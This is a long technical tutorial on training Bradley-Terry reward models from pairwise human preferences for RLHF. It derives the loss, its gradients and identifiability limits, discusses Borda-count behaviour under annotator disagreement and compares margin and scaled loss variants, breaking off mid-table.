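# Training a Bradley-Terry reward model on pairwise human preferences

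## What a reward model is and how it is used

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score. A higher score means that people are more likely to prefer the response over others to the same prompt. Developers of chat assistants train reward models because no one can specify in code what makes an answer good, though most readers can say, for example, which of two apology letters they would rather receive. The model generalises from tens of thousands of such choices, so it can score responses that no person has read.

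The most common reward model design is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published a statistical model of paired comparisons in 1952. To build a Bradley-Terry reward model, developers take a language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. They then train it to score the response people preferred higher than the other response in each pair. The reward model is one component of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI credited when it announced ChatGPT.

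### From a pretrained model to preference pairs

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the order of the steps in RLHF to InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model. RLHF starts with a pretrained language model, a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Such a model does little besides continue text. In Lambert's example, Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 405B was given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush's name, then went on to the governor of Florida, a gambling law and a remark about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had also gone through the later training stages, answered in two sentences.

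The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers train the model further on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses, and the result is called the SFT model. According to Lambert, the early recipe used about 10,000 examples at this stage.

Suppose a user asks the SFT model for a note asking a neighbour to stop playing music after eleven. The model picks each token partly at random, so two runs give different notes. One reads: "Hi Sam, could you keep the music down after eleven on weeknights? I start work at six. Thanks!" The other reads: "Your noise is unacceptable. Stop it or I will complain to the landlord." Most annotators pick the first, so it becomes the chosen response and the second becomes the rejected response. The prompt and the two responses form one preference pair. The training data for InstructGPT's reward model contained 33,000 prompts.

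Real collections add more checks. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, built a dataset of 40,476 comparisons using responses from 17 language models. Each comparison paired responses to the same prompt from two different models, and three to five people judged each pair. The annotators said which response was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and they justified the choice in 10 to 50 words. The team dropped any pair that any annotator had marked as having no valid response. For the rest, it kept the three judgements that agreed most closely, and dropped the pair if even those three differed widely. Agreement in the finished dataset is high (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the filtering accounts for some of that, and new annotators judging the same pairs would presumably disagree more often.

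### Why people compare instead of giving marks

Annotators compare responses instead of marking each one out of ten because they do not share a scale. Marks look simpler and would give the score directly, but a generous reader might give a polite note an 8 where a strict reader gives it a 6, and the strict reader may become more lenient after an hour of worse material. Both would still put the note above a threat. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, states that comparisons have the advantage of often being easier and more reliable than assigning scalar rewards.

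There are signs of the same problem in the HelpSteer3 data, whose annotators did grade the strength of their preferences. The annotators came from two companies. Judgements from one company's annotators cluster around "better" in either direction, while those from the other's cluster around no difference. Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies' training gave annotators different habits, but say the second group may also have had easier prompts. Either way, the strength of a preference is harder to measure than its direction, and most reward-model training uses only the direction.

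A preference for the first note over the second does not show whether both are good or both are poor. A reward model that gives each response a single number also cannot represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives this limitation as the reason some researchers replace the scalar reward with a game between responses.

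### Training on the pairs, and the terms it needs

A reward model consists of a backbone and a reward head. The backbone is a language model without its next-token output layer. The reward head is a layer that turns the backbone's final hidden state (the list of numbers the network has computed by the end of the text) into the score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports that backbones range from about 350 million to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

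Before training, the scores are meaningless. The polite note might score 0.2 and the threat 0.5. A loss measures how badly the model does on an example. The Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(Δ), depends only on Δ, the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. Here Δ is −0.3, which has the wrong sign, so the loss is fairly high. The gradient describes how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. Training moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with other pairs. Later, the polite note might score 1.6 and the threat −0.4, a gap of 2.0.

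An epoch is one full pass over the training pairs. A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one moment in training, so a single run can produce several checkpoints to choose from. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained a reward model with a 72-billion-parameter backbone on 82,000 pairs for one epoch, which took about 320 steps at 256 pairs per step.

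A network that large can lower its loss by fitting chance patterns in the training pairs, such as one annotator's dislike of exclamation marks, that do not hold for new pairs. This overfitting does not show in the training loss, which keeps falling, so developers keep some preference pairs out of training. They use some of these as a validation set to choose settings and checkpoints, and others as a test set to report the final result.

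### What developers do with the scores

The method takes its name from the reward model's use in reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, starts as a copy of the SFT model. It writes several notes to the neighbour, the reward model scores each one, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to make tokens from high-scoring notes more likely. Most recipes also penalise the policy for drifting far from its starting point, because the score is only a proxy for quality and can keep rising after true quality has begun to fall (overoptimisation).

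Nemotron-Cascade reports recent results from training a policy with a reward model. The policy produced eight responses per prompt, and each response's reward was its score relative to the group's average. After this stage, an 8-billion-parameter policy rose from 71.7 to 89.9 on ArenaHard, a test in which a language model judges open-ended answers. It also improved on mathematics and programming tests, although the prompts for this stage included neither subject. Wang and colleagues attribute this to shorter and less repetitive answers. On IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys literal instructions such as a word limit, its score fell from 66.3 to 45.5. The researchers attribute the drop partly to overlap between the training and test prompts, and partly to the reward model favouring qualities that conflict with strict constraints. Later training stages reversed the drop in their final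 models, but its size suggests that a preference score can miss whether a response follows strict instructions.

Reward models also have simpler uses that need no reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates several responses, for example sixteen, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy unchanged but requires generating sixteen times as many responses. Rejection sampling uses the same selection for training. Developers generate many responses, keep those with the highest scores, and fine-tune on them as if they were demonstrations. Developers can also use the scores to remove weak examples from an existing fine-tuning set.

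### Where the method came from

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a "law of comparative judgment", which treats each judgement between two things as a noisy reading of their positions on a hidden scale. He applied it to weights and handwriting samples, and soon afterwards to attitudes, by asking people which of two statements was more favourable to capital punishment. Bradley and Terry's 1952 model gives each item a positive strength. An item's chance of winning a comparison is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, so an item of strength 3 has a 75% chance of beating an item of strength 1. Ernst Zermelo had already studied the same model in the 1920s to rank players from tournament results.

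In those settings, each item has a separate strength estimated from its comparisons. A reward model instead computes the strength from the text, so it can score a note that no annotator has seen.

Machine learning systems learned from human scores before they learned from comparisons. In TAMER, an early system that Lambert places near the start of this history, people scored an agent's actions one by one and the system learned a reward model from the scores. Paul Christiano and colleagues (2017) instead showed people two short clips of an agent's behaviour, in Atari games among other tasks, and asked them to pick the better one. They trained a reward predictor on those choices while the agent learned to maximise the predicted reward. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019. According to Lambert, their paper already contained much of today's vocabulary,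 including terms for the reward model and the penalty on drift from the original model. Later work applied the method to summarisation, then to InstructGPT and ChatGPT.

### Scalar models beside checkers and written critiques

A reward model that returns only a score is called a scalar reward model. In 2025 and 2026, it is used alongside two other sources of reward.

One is an automatic check, in which a program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or run tests on code. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and they now use it for much of the training for reasoning. No such check exists for the note to the neighbour. Wang and colleagues make the same point about an engaging story when they explain why they kept collecting human preferences for HelpSteer3.

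The Nemotron-Cascade recipe, from December 2025, uses both a reward model and automatic checks. It first ran reinforcement learning against a scalar Bradley-Terry model, then against checks for instructions, mathematics, code and software repair, in that order. The team left mathematics prompts out of the reward-model stage because including them in early experiments lowered the score on AIME25, a competition mathematics test, by about 2%. A rule that checks for "a summary within 300 words" gives full reward to a bad 200-word summary, and training on such rules alone undid some of the gains from the preference stage.

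The other alternative is the generative reward model, a language model that reads the prompt and the responses and writes a verdict, usually after a critique. *RRC* (2026) treats scalar and generative models as the two mainstream types. A generative model can work through a problem before deciding, but this takes more compute. A scalar model needs one pass through the network per response, while a critique can take hundreds of tokens, each with its own pass. Comparing two responses at a time adds to the compute needed during reinforcement learning, because eight responses make 28 possible pairs but need only eight individual scores. *IRPM* (2026) aims to reduce that overhead by training generative models to assess one response at a time.

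Lambert writes in the reward-model chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that generative judges tend to be less accurate on reward-model tests. But this depends on the test. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare their own models with published models of both kinds on three benchmarks: RewardBench, the oldest and easiest; RM-Bench, which tests small differences in content and is designed to neutralise style; and JudgeBench, which tests objective judgements on hard tasks. The fairest comparison is among the four entries that are Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters.

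| Model | How it judges | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | scalar score | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| BR-RM | written reasoning | 91.0 | 85.0 | not reported |
| F/S-RM, slow mode | written reasoning | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 |
| F/S-RM, fast mode | verdict in the first token | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 |

The scalar model leads on RewardBench and, narrowly, on JudgeBench, while the reasoning models lead on RM-Bench. When Wu and colleagues split RM-Bench by difficulty, scalar models did better on the easy cases and generative models on the hard ones. However, the models were trained on very different amounts of data. Skywork's model learned from some 20 million annotations, while Wu and colleagues' own model, F/S-RM, used 20,000 examples. Written reasoning may make better use of scarce labels, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure. HelpSteer3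 held the preference data fixed and also reports higher scores from generative models. F/S-RM combines the two approaches by giving a quick verdict and writing out its reasoning only when that verdict is uncertain, which uses 22.5% fewer tokens with no loss in average accuracy.

A judge's written critique is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' critiques with ones written by people and found that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts rested on bad reasons, as did 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter open judge. A judge can be right without good reasons because there are only two possible verdicts, so a guess is correct half the time.

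Scalar models also remain in use in research. *OR Else* (July 2026), a paper on a new reinforcement-learning method, trains a small one on 8,000 pairs and uses it as the fixed reward in every experiment. It is less settled whether written reasoning improves a judge's training signal as well as its test score. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that judges trained to reason first were more accurate on fixed data, but judges that only named a winner trained better creative-writing policies in seven of eight settings. Another language model rated those policies. Both kinds of judge were generative, so it is unknown how a scalar model would have performed.

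## The Bradley-Terry loss

The loss −log σ(Δ) follows from Bradley and Terry's 1952 model in a few lines of algebra. The same algebra shows which pairs change the reward model most and what the model cannot learn from any number of comparisons.

### From strengths to a loss

Write p₁ and p₂ for the Bradley-Terry strengths of two responses to one prompt, both positive. The probability that a person prefers the first is

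P(1 beats 2) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂).

A neural network outputs any number, positive or negative, so its score r cannot serve as a strength directly. Setting p = exp(r) solves this, because an exponential is always positive:

P(1 beats 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Dividing the top and the bottom by exp(r₁) leaves an expression that depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))) = σ(r₁ − r₂).

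The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that equals 0.5 at zero, approaches 1 for large positive inputs, and approaches 0 for large negative ones. When the annotator chose the first response, the score gap Δ is r₁ − r₂, and σ(Δ) is the model's probability for that choice.

If the judgements are independent of one another, the probability of a whole dataset of labels is the product of σ(Δ) over all its pairs. This product is the likelihood, and training looks for the parameters that make it as large as possible. A product of 80,000 numbers below 1 is too small for a computer to store, so developers take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. They then flip the sign, so that a better model has a lower value, and divide by the number of pairs n:

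L = −(1/n) × the sum of log σ(Δ) over all pairs.

The loss has to take the logarithm of each pair's probability before averaging because, as Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling*, maximising the average probability is a different objective from maximising the average log-probability. Suppose one model gives the observed labels of two pairs probabilities of 0.99 and 0.45, and another gives 0.70 to both. The first model has a higher average probability (0.72 against 0.70) but also a higher loss (0.404 against 0.357).

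Papers and code also use a second form of the loss. Since σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)),

−log σ(Δ) = log(1 + exp(−Δ)).

The function log(1 + exp(z)) is called softplus, so the loss −log σ(Δ) is the softplus of −Δ. The two forms are mathematically equal, but computing σ first and then taking its logarithm can fail. At a gap of −200, 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds σ to zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Libraries therefore offer log-sigmoid as a single function.

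Suppose that, partway through training, the reward model scores the polite note to the neighbour 1.3 and the threat 0.4, a gap of 0.9. Since exp(−0.9) = 0.407, the probability that a person prefers the polite note is 1/1.407 = 0.711, and the loss is −log 0.711 = 0.341. If the annotator had picked the threat, the gap would be −0.9, the probability 0.289 and the loss 1.241. For any pair, the two possible losses differ by exactly the size of the gap, which here is 0.9.

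An uninformative model gives both responses the same score, so its loss is log 2, or 0.693, on every pair. Even a perfect model has a loss above zero when people disagree. If 71.1% of people prefer the polite note, a model with a gap of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.711 × 0.341 + 0.289 × 1.241 = 0.601, and no other gap gives a lower one. A loss of 0.60 could therefore come from a mediocre model on easy pairs or a perfect model on pairs where people disagree.

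### Which pairs move the model

The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap Δ is −σ(−Δ). It is negative, so widening the gap lowers the loss. Its magnitude, σ(−Δ), is the pair's weight in the update and equals the probability the model assigned to the opposite label.

| Score gap Δ | Probability of the observed label | Loss | Gradient weight σ(−Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.982 |
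| −0.9 | 0.289 | 1.241 | 0.711 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.711 | 0.341 | 0.289 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The gradient of this loss is largest for pairs that the model gets badly wrong. A pair's weight in the gradient is 0.5 when the two scores are tied and rises towards 1 as the model misorders the pair by a wider margin, so the common claim that the gradient is largest when the scores are close is wrong. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), which fits the same objective to the records of hospital patients who did or did not go into shock, correctly states that misordered pairs contribute most.

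The mistaken version describes a different objective, maximising the average probability. Under that objective, the weight would be σ(Δ)σ(−Δ), which is largest at Δ = 0 and approaches zero as Δ moves far in either direction. A pair with Δ = −4 would get a weight of 0.018 instead of 0.982. Taking the logarithm divides the weight by σ(Δ), which removes the damping on misranked pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* finds similar damping in yes/no classifiers trained on the squared error of their probabilities, and notes that cross-entropy losses, which include the Bradley-Terry loss, don't have it.

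Wrong labels can have a disproportionate effect on training. If an annotator mislabels a pair that the model already orders correctly by a gap of 4, the pair enters training at −4 and has as much weight as about 55 correctly labelled pairs at +4. When honest annotators disagree, the opposing updates balance. If 71.1% of labels favour one response, this happens at a gap of 0.9, where the upward push is 0.711 × 0.289 and the downward push is 0.289 × 0.711. If the labels are unanimous, there is no opposing update and the gap can grow without limit.

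The weight is only one factor in the update. The reward head computes the score as w·h + b, where h is the final hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The constant cancels in the gap, so it never receives any gradient. For the weights, the gradient is

−σ(−Δ) × (h of the chosen response − h of the rejected response).

A training step with learning rate η therefore widens the reward gap Δ by η × σ(−Δ) × the squared distance between the two hidden states, counting only the update to the head. If the model gets two pairs equally wrong but one pair's hidden states are ten times closer together, this update widens that pair's gap by a hundredth as much.

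In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) argue that this dependence on distance holds reward models back on the pairs that need fine judgement. A refusal and a compliant answer to a harmful request read very differently, and their hidden states are far apart. Two programs that differ by one logical error have nearly the same hidden state, although only one works. The dependence on distance is exact for the head. For the backbone, Xie and colleagues prove only that the gradient has an upper limit proportional to the distance, and only if the backbone's derivatives change smoothly, so they also measured the gradient. They grouped pairs with almost equal score gaps and found that the gradient grew with distance within each group. On RewardBench, the reasoning pairs had both the smallest distances and the smallest gradients.

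The remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the running average distance and divides it by that pair's own distance. Four pairs of reward models, each trained on 80,000 preference pairs, were tested on RewardBench.

| Backbone and training data | Reasoning, plain loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Overall, plain loss | Overall, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 75.4 | 80.7 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
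| Llama 3.2 3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 77.5 | 80.7 | 78.6 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Skywork | 67.1 | 74.6 | 80.3 | 81.5 |

The gains are largest where the theory predicts, which is the best evidence for the theory. However, accuracy on chat fell from 86.0 to 83.8 in the last setting, and the overall gain was about one point on RM-Bench, which tests small differences. Both backbones are also small, and a larger one might already separate the two programs well enough for the imbalance to matter less. NormBT also raises the weight of every close pair, including those that are close because the responses are equally good and the annotator picked one more or less at random. Xie and colleagues' argument for NormBT relies on well-curated data, in which a small distance usually marks a hard pair with a clear answer.

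### What the pairs leave undetermined

Take any reward model r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y the response, and add to every score some function f(x) of the prompt alone. The new gap between a chosen response c and a rejected response d is

[r(x, c) + f(x)] − [r(x, d) + f(x)] = r(x, c) − r(x, d).

The added function cancels in every pair, so no comparison between responses to the same prompt can distinguish the two models. They have the same loss, the same gradient with respect to the gap and the same preference accuracy on both training and held-out pairs. Lambert gives the special case in which f is a constant, but f can be any function of the prompt. For example, it could raise the scores of the notes to the neighbour from 1.3 and 0.4 to 101.3 and 100.4 while leaving two answers to a geography question at 2 and 1.

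The preference probabilities determine the scores up to a constant for each prompt. If two models agree on the gap between every two responses to a prompt, their scores differ by the same amount on each response. The size of a gap has a fixed meaning. A gap of 0.9 corresponds to a 71.1% probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred, so doubling all the scores changes the loss.

A trained network's scores still include some offset f(x) for each prompt, which depends on the network's starting weights and training settings, not on the labels. This offset is harmless in best-of-N sampling, where every candidate answers the same prompt, and in reinforcement learning that compares each response with the average for its own prompt, as Nemotron-Cascade does. It can cause errors when developers filter a fine-tuning set with one score threshold for all prompts, because the threshold may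 delete good answers on one topic and keep poor ones on another. Developers can keep scores near zero by convention, but that adds no information about which prompt received the better answer.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, propose supplying the missing information by comparing responses to different prompts. They find nothing in the theory that requires a shared prompt. Their main argument is that annotators label these pairs more accurately, because the responses differ more in quality on average. Two responses that one language model writes to the same prompt are often about equally good, and then annotators often pick the worse one. In their worked case, quality follows a bell curve and an annotator is right with probability σ(β × the difference in quality), where β stands for skill. Annotators label 67.5% of pairs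 correctly when β times the spread of quality is 1, and 84.3% when it is √10.

Part of that larger difference comes from the prompts, though. If easy questions tend to get better answers, many of the labels will reflect which question was easier, which does little to help a policy choose among answers to one question. It is also unclear what an annotator would mean by ranking a polite note above a competent proof.

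Even the gaps between rewards are harder to learn than the formula suggests. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with a public chatbot leaderboard that compared 130 models 1.7 million times, with each model appearing in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. In a preference dataset, each response typically appears once, so N responses give only N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate strengths takes at least on the order of N log N. Reward models can learn from so few comparisons only because what they learn from the text of one pair carries over to others. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a simple network working on fixed text representations, the estimated gaps approach the true ones as the data grow. The error bound gets worse for lopsided pairs. A preference of 99% corresponds to a gap of 4.6 and one of 99.9% to 6.9, and telling them apart takes a great many labels.

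### What the model assumes about people

Sun and colleagues also state the assumptions under which the formula describes annotators. Every response has a fixed true score. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each of the two scores and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between the two biases varies across annotators according to the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution. The share of annotators who pick the first response then equals σ of the first response's true score minus the second's.

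If the difference between the biases follows a normal distribution instead, the result is Thurstone's 1927 model. The two models give similar probabilities except in the tails. Under Thurstone's model, the loss on a badly misordered pair grows with the square of the reward gap and the gradient weight is unbounded, so a mislabelled pair would do more damage than under Bradley-Terry, where the weight never exceeds 1. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula as a special case of a model in which each response has a probability distribution over scores. Many kinds of noise lead to roughly the same loss, so the exact shape of the noise is the least worrying of the assumptions.

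The more important assumption is that each response has a single score and that nothing else about the comparison matters. This implies that gaps between scores add up. If the polite note beats a blunt one 71.1% of the time, which is a gap of 0.9, and the blunt one beats the threat equally often, then the polite note must beat the threat 85.8% of the time, which is a gap of 1.8.

Near-copies break this rule. Suppose the polite note contains a typo and a second version corrects it. Perhaps 95% of people shown both pick the corrected version, which requires a score gap of 2.9. If a warm but rambling note ties with the original, the model has to predict that the corrected version also beats the rambling note 95% of the time, even though the typo would hardly affect that choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among the method's limits, since a response's score is the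 same whatever it is compared with. It also notes that the method has no outcome for a tie and combines safety and helpfulness into one number.

No set of scores fits circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) even roughly. Suppose the majority is the same size for each pair. The three score gaps (A minus B, B minus C, C minus A) always sum to zero. Because the loss is convex in the gap, its average over the three pairs is at least its value at a gap of zero, which is log 2. The model therefore minimizes the loss by giving all three responses the same score, as an untrained model would. This holds whether the majority is 60% or 100%.

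Pooled preferences can form a cycle even when each annotator is consistent. If three annotators rank the responses, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. When a dataset combines labels from several people, it is therefore unclear what the fitted score measures.

### Disagreement and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, with hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count. Hidden context is anything that affects the label but that the reward model does not see, such as the annotator's identity, instructions or mood. A response's Borda count is its average chance of winning against all the alternatives, which is equivalent to an old voting rule in which candidates collect points for every rival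 placed below them.

The reason is short. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each response's score is zero. For response a, that condition reads

the sum over all c of σ(score of a − score of c) = the sum over all c of P(a beats c).

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is the number people gave it. If we count half a win for each response against itself, the left side is the same increasing function of the response's score for every response. So the response with more observed wins must have the higher score. The published proof adds a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a minimum exists.

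The fitted scores can contradict the majority's preference. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C with 60% of the votes, while B gets 40% against A and 100% against C. B therefore has the higher average win rate, 70% to A's 60%, and gets the higher score. The fitted scores are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. If C had not been sampled, A would have come first, even though every annotator ranks C below B.

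A Bradley-Terry reward model can also favour responses that give users less total benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the mention is worth +10 to the 20% of users who are poor and −1 to the other 80%, who find it mildly annoying. The average effect is +1.2 per user, yet 80% of the labels go against the mention, so the reward model learns to give it a lower score. Comparisons record which response a person prefers but not how much it matters to them. In the theorem's terms, each person contributes a response's percentile rank among the alternatives, so intense preferences shrink towards mild ones, which hurts the poorer students here. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that giving full weight to whoever holds the most extreme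 preferences could be dangerous too.

A different loss would not fix this in general. They prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are, because the data does not contain the necessary information. They also show that the Borda order matches the order by average benefit if hidden context acts like the same kind of random noise on every response. This condition mostly holds when annotators are merely careless, but not when their interests are opposed.

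Their experiment used HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They trained three reward models and tested them on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful response above the safe one in 3.7% of cases, the model trained only on helpfulness labels in 52.4%, and the model trained on both in 25.1%. The last result fits the theorem, but almost any way of averaging the two sets of labels would also give a rate between the other two. A simulation with a known answer gives stronger evidence. Its learned scores closely followed the Borda count and departed from the average benefit.

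Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models that output a range of scores for each response instead of one number. Ranking each response by the low end of its range cut the jailbreak figure to 13.4% in the better of two versions. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model on the same data.

The theorem assumes that every pair of alternatives is equally likely to be compared. Real datasets violate this assumption because developers sample responses from particular models, which write some kinds of answer far more often than others. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of unequal sampling in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*. They used a system that predicts the outcomes of a robot's push, rather than a reward model, and a judge compared pairs of candidate outcomes by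 how close they were to what happened. They drew most candidates from the system's own predictions, and the best Bradley-Terry fit ranked outcomes differently from the Borda count in 107 of 153 conditions.

Fitting the model balances each response's predicted wins against its observed wins, so under unequal sampling each opponent counts in proportion to how often it appears. A response can therefore rank higher because it was mostly compared with weak ones. This would not matter if people's preferences followed the Bradley-Terry formula, because the model would account for the strength of each opponent. When they don't, the ranking depends partly on which responses the developers paired.

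### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues answer much of this criticism by arguing that a reward model can be useful without accurate probabilities. Someone who uses one to pick the best of sixteen responses only needs the best response to score highest, and any increasing transformation of the true score achieves that. They call this property order consistency. It requires only that annotators be right more often as the true difference between responses grows, whatever the shape of that relationship, so both the logistic and the normal model qualify.

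They conclude that the Bradley-Terry loss is one option among several, and they offer a simpler one. Their method splits every pair, labels the chosen response 1 and the rejected response 0, and trains an ordinary classifier to predict each response's label separately. The classifier's output before conversion to a probability serves as the score. They compared the approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two datasets, and report that the classifier is effective. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, the classifier's loss changes when a function of the prompt is added to the scores. But this adds no information about how good or bad the two responses to a prompt were, because every prompt contributes one winner and one loser, and the classifier learns to centre each prompt's scores regardless of their quality.

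The formal guarantee behind order consistency is weak for real preference data. If a model agrees with the annotators' labels at a rate of at least 1 − δε, the guarantee is that it orders pairs correctly at a rate of at least 1 − 4ε − κ − δ, where κ is the share of pairs on which annotators are not reliable enough. With δ and ε both at 0.05, the model would have to match 99.75% of the labels, and the guaranteed rate of correct ordering would still be at most 75%. In Sun and colleagues' worked example, annotators are right on 67.5% to 84.3% of pairs, so no model could match 99.75% of fresh labels. Order may still matter more than calibration, but this bound does little to establish that.

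Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, not just their order, because it raises the policy's average score. Suppose one policy always writes responses that score 1, and another writes responses that score 0 half the time and 3 the other half. The second has the higher average, 1.5. Compressing the top of the scale so that 3 becomes 1.2 preserves the order but lowers the second policy's average to 0.6, below the first's. Best-of-N sampling and rejection sampling would still select the same responses, but a policy trained on the compressed scores would learn to favor responses that reliably score 1.

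The reply also does not cover cases in which annotators have opposed interests. Order consistency assumes that most annotators prefer the truly better response, and that this majority grows as the difference in quality grows. In the Pell Grant example, 80% of annotators prefer the less beneficial answer, so a model that reproduces their order perfectly still ranks the more beneficial answer last.

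## Variants of the loss: preference strength, ties, soft labels and score centring

The plain Bradley-Terry loss uses only the direction of each preference, but annotators may also mark one response as much better, call two responses equal, or rank five at once. Some variants of the loss use these extra labels, and others fix the zero point of the scores, which comparisons don't determine. To illustrate each variant, take the polite note and the threat, which score 1.3 and 0.4. The gap is 0.9, so the plain loss is 0.341 and the pair's gradient weight is 0.289. Suppose the annotator also marked the polite note as "much better".

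### Subtracting a margin

The margin loss is

−log σ(Δ − m),

where the margin term m is a constant that is larger for stronger preferences. It needs a strength label on every pair. Meta's researchers proposed it in *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on their chat models of that name. Their annotators chose among four levels, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better or unsure", and the team tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 as well as smaller ones of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. With a margin of 3, the gap of 0.9 between the two notes falls short by 2.1. The loss rises to 2.216 and the gradient weight to 0.891.

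On Meta's helpfulness test set, accuracy was 62.5% without a margin, 63.0% with the small margins and 62.9% with the large ones. The large margins raised accuracy on the clearest pairs from 79.1% to 80.7%, but lowered it on near-ties from 54.5% to 54.3%.

The margins also pushed the scores towards two extremes, with few in between, and larger margins had a stronger effect. Meta's researchers warn that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a shift. The shift happens because a margin increases the score gap at which the loss is lowest. Suppose 71.1% of annotators prefer the polite note, the rest prefer the threat, and all of them mark their preference as strong. The plain loss is lowest at a gap of 0.9, but with a margin of 3 it is lowest at 3.38. Since σ(3.38) is 0.967, σ(Δ) no longer estimates the share of people who prefer a response.

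Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 because, according to Lambert, the team saw diminishing improvements after scaling. As the Llama 2 chat models improved, a growing share of Meta's pairs fell into the lowest strength level, where the margin is zero and the loss is the standard Bradley-Terry loss. This may have contributed to the diminishing improvements.

Margins can be set without human ratings. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) compares a constant margin with margins based on GPT-4's scores and finds little difference in how well the models rerank answers. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) derives margins from the reward model's confidence and reports better accuracy and downstream results.

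### Weighting pairs by strength

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, moved the strength label outside the logarithm. Their scaled loss is

−m log σ(Δ),

with m equal to 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This has the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair three times. The loss on the two notes becomes 1.023. At this gap, the scaled loss and the large margin give the pair almost the same gradient weight, but they differ at other gaps.

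| Loss on a "much better" pair | Weight at Δ = −0.9 | Weight at Δ = 0.9 | Weight at Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.711 | 0.289 | 0.018 |
| Margin of 1 | 0.870 | 0.525 | 0.047 |
| Margin of 3 | 0.980 | 0.891 | 0.269 |
| Scaled by 3 | 2.133 | 0.867 | 0.054 |

Under the margin loss, no pair's weight can exceed 1, and much of the training goes to widening gaps that already have the right sign. The scaled loss concentrates on strong preferences that the model gets wrong. The margin loss can be high for a pair the model already orders correctly, but the gradient on that pair still widens its gap. Wang and colleagues' argument that this high loss could move a model away from correct predictions is therefore not quite right, though such pairs do take up a larger share of each update.

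The team trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 6,766 pairs with each of the three losses and tested the resulting models on RewardBench. They also repeated the comparison starting from a model they had first trained to predict helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4.

| Loss | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall | Overall, ratings model as start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
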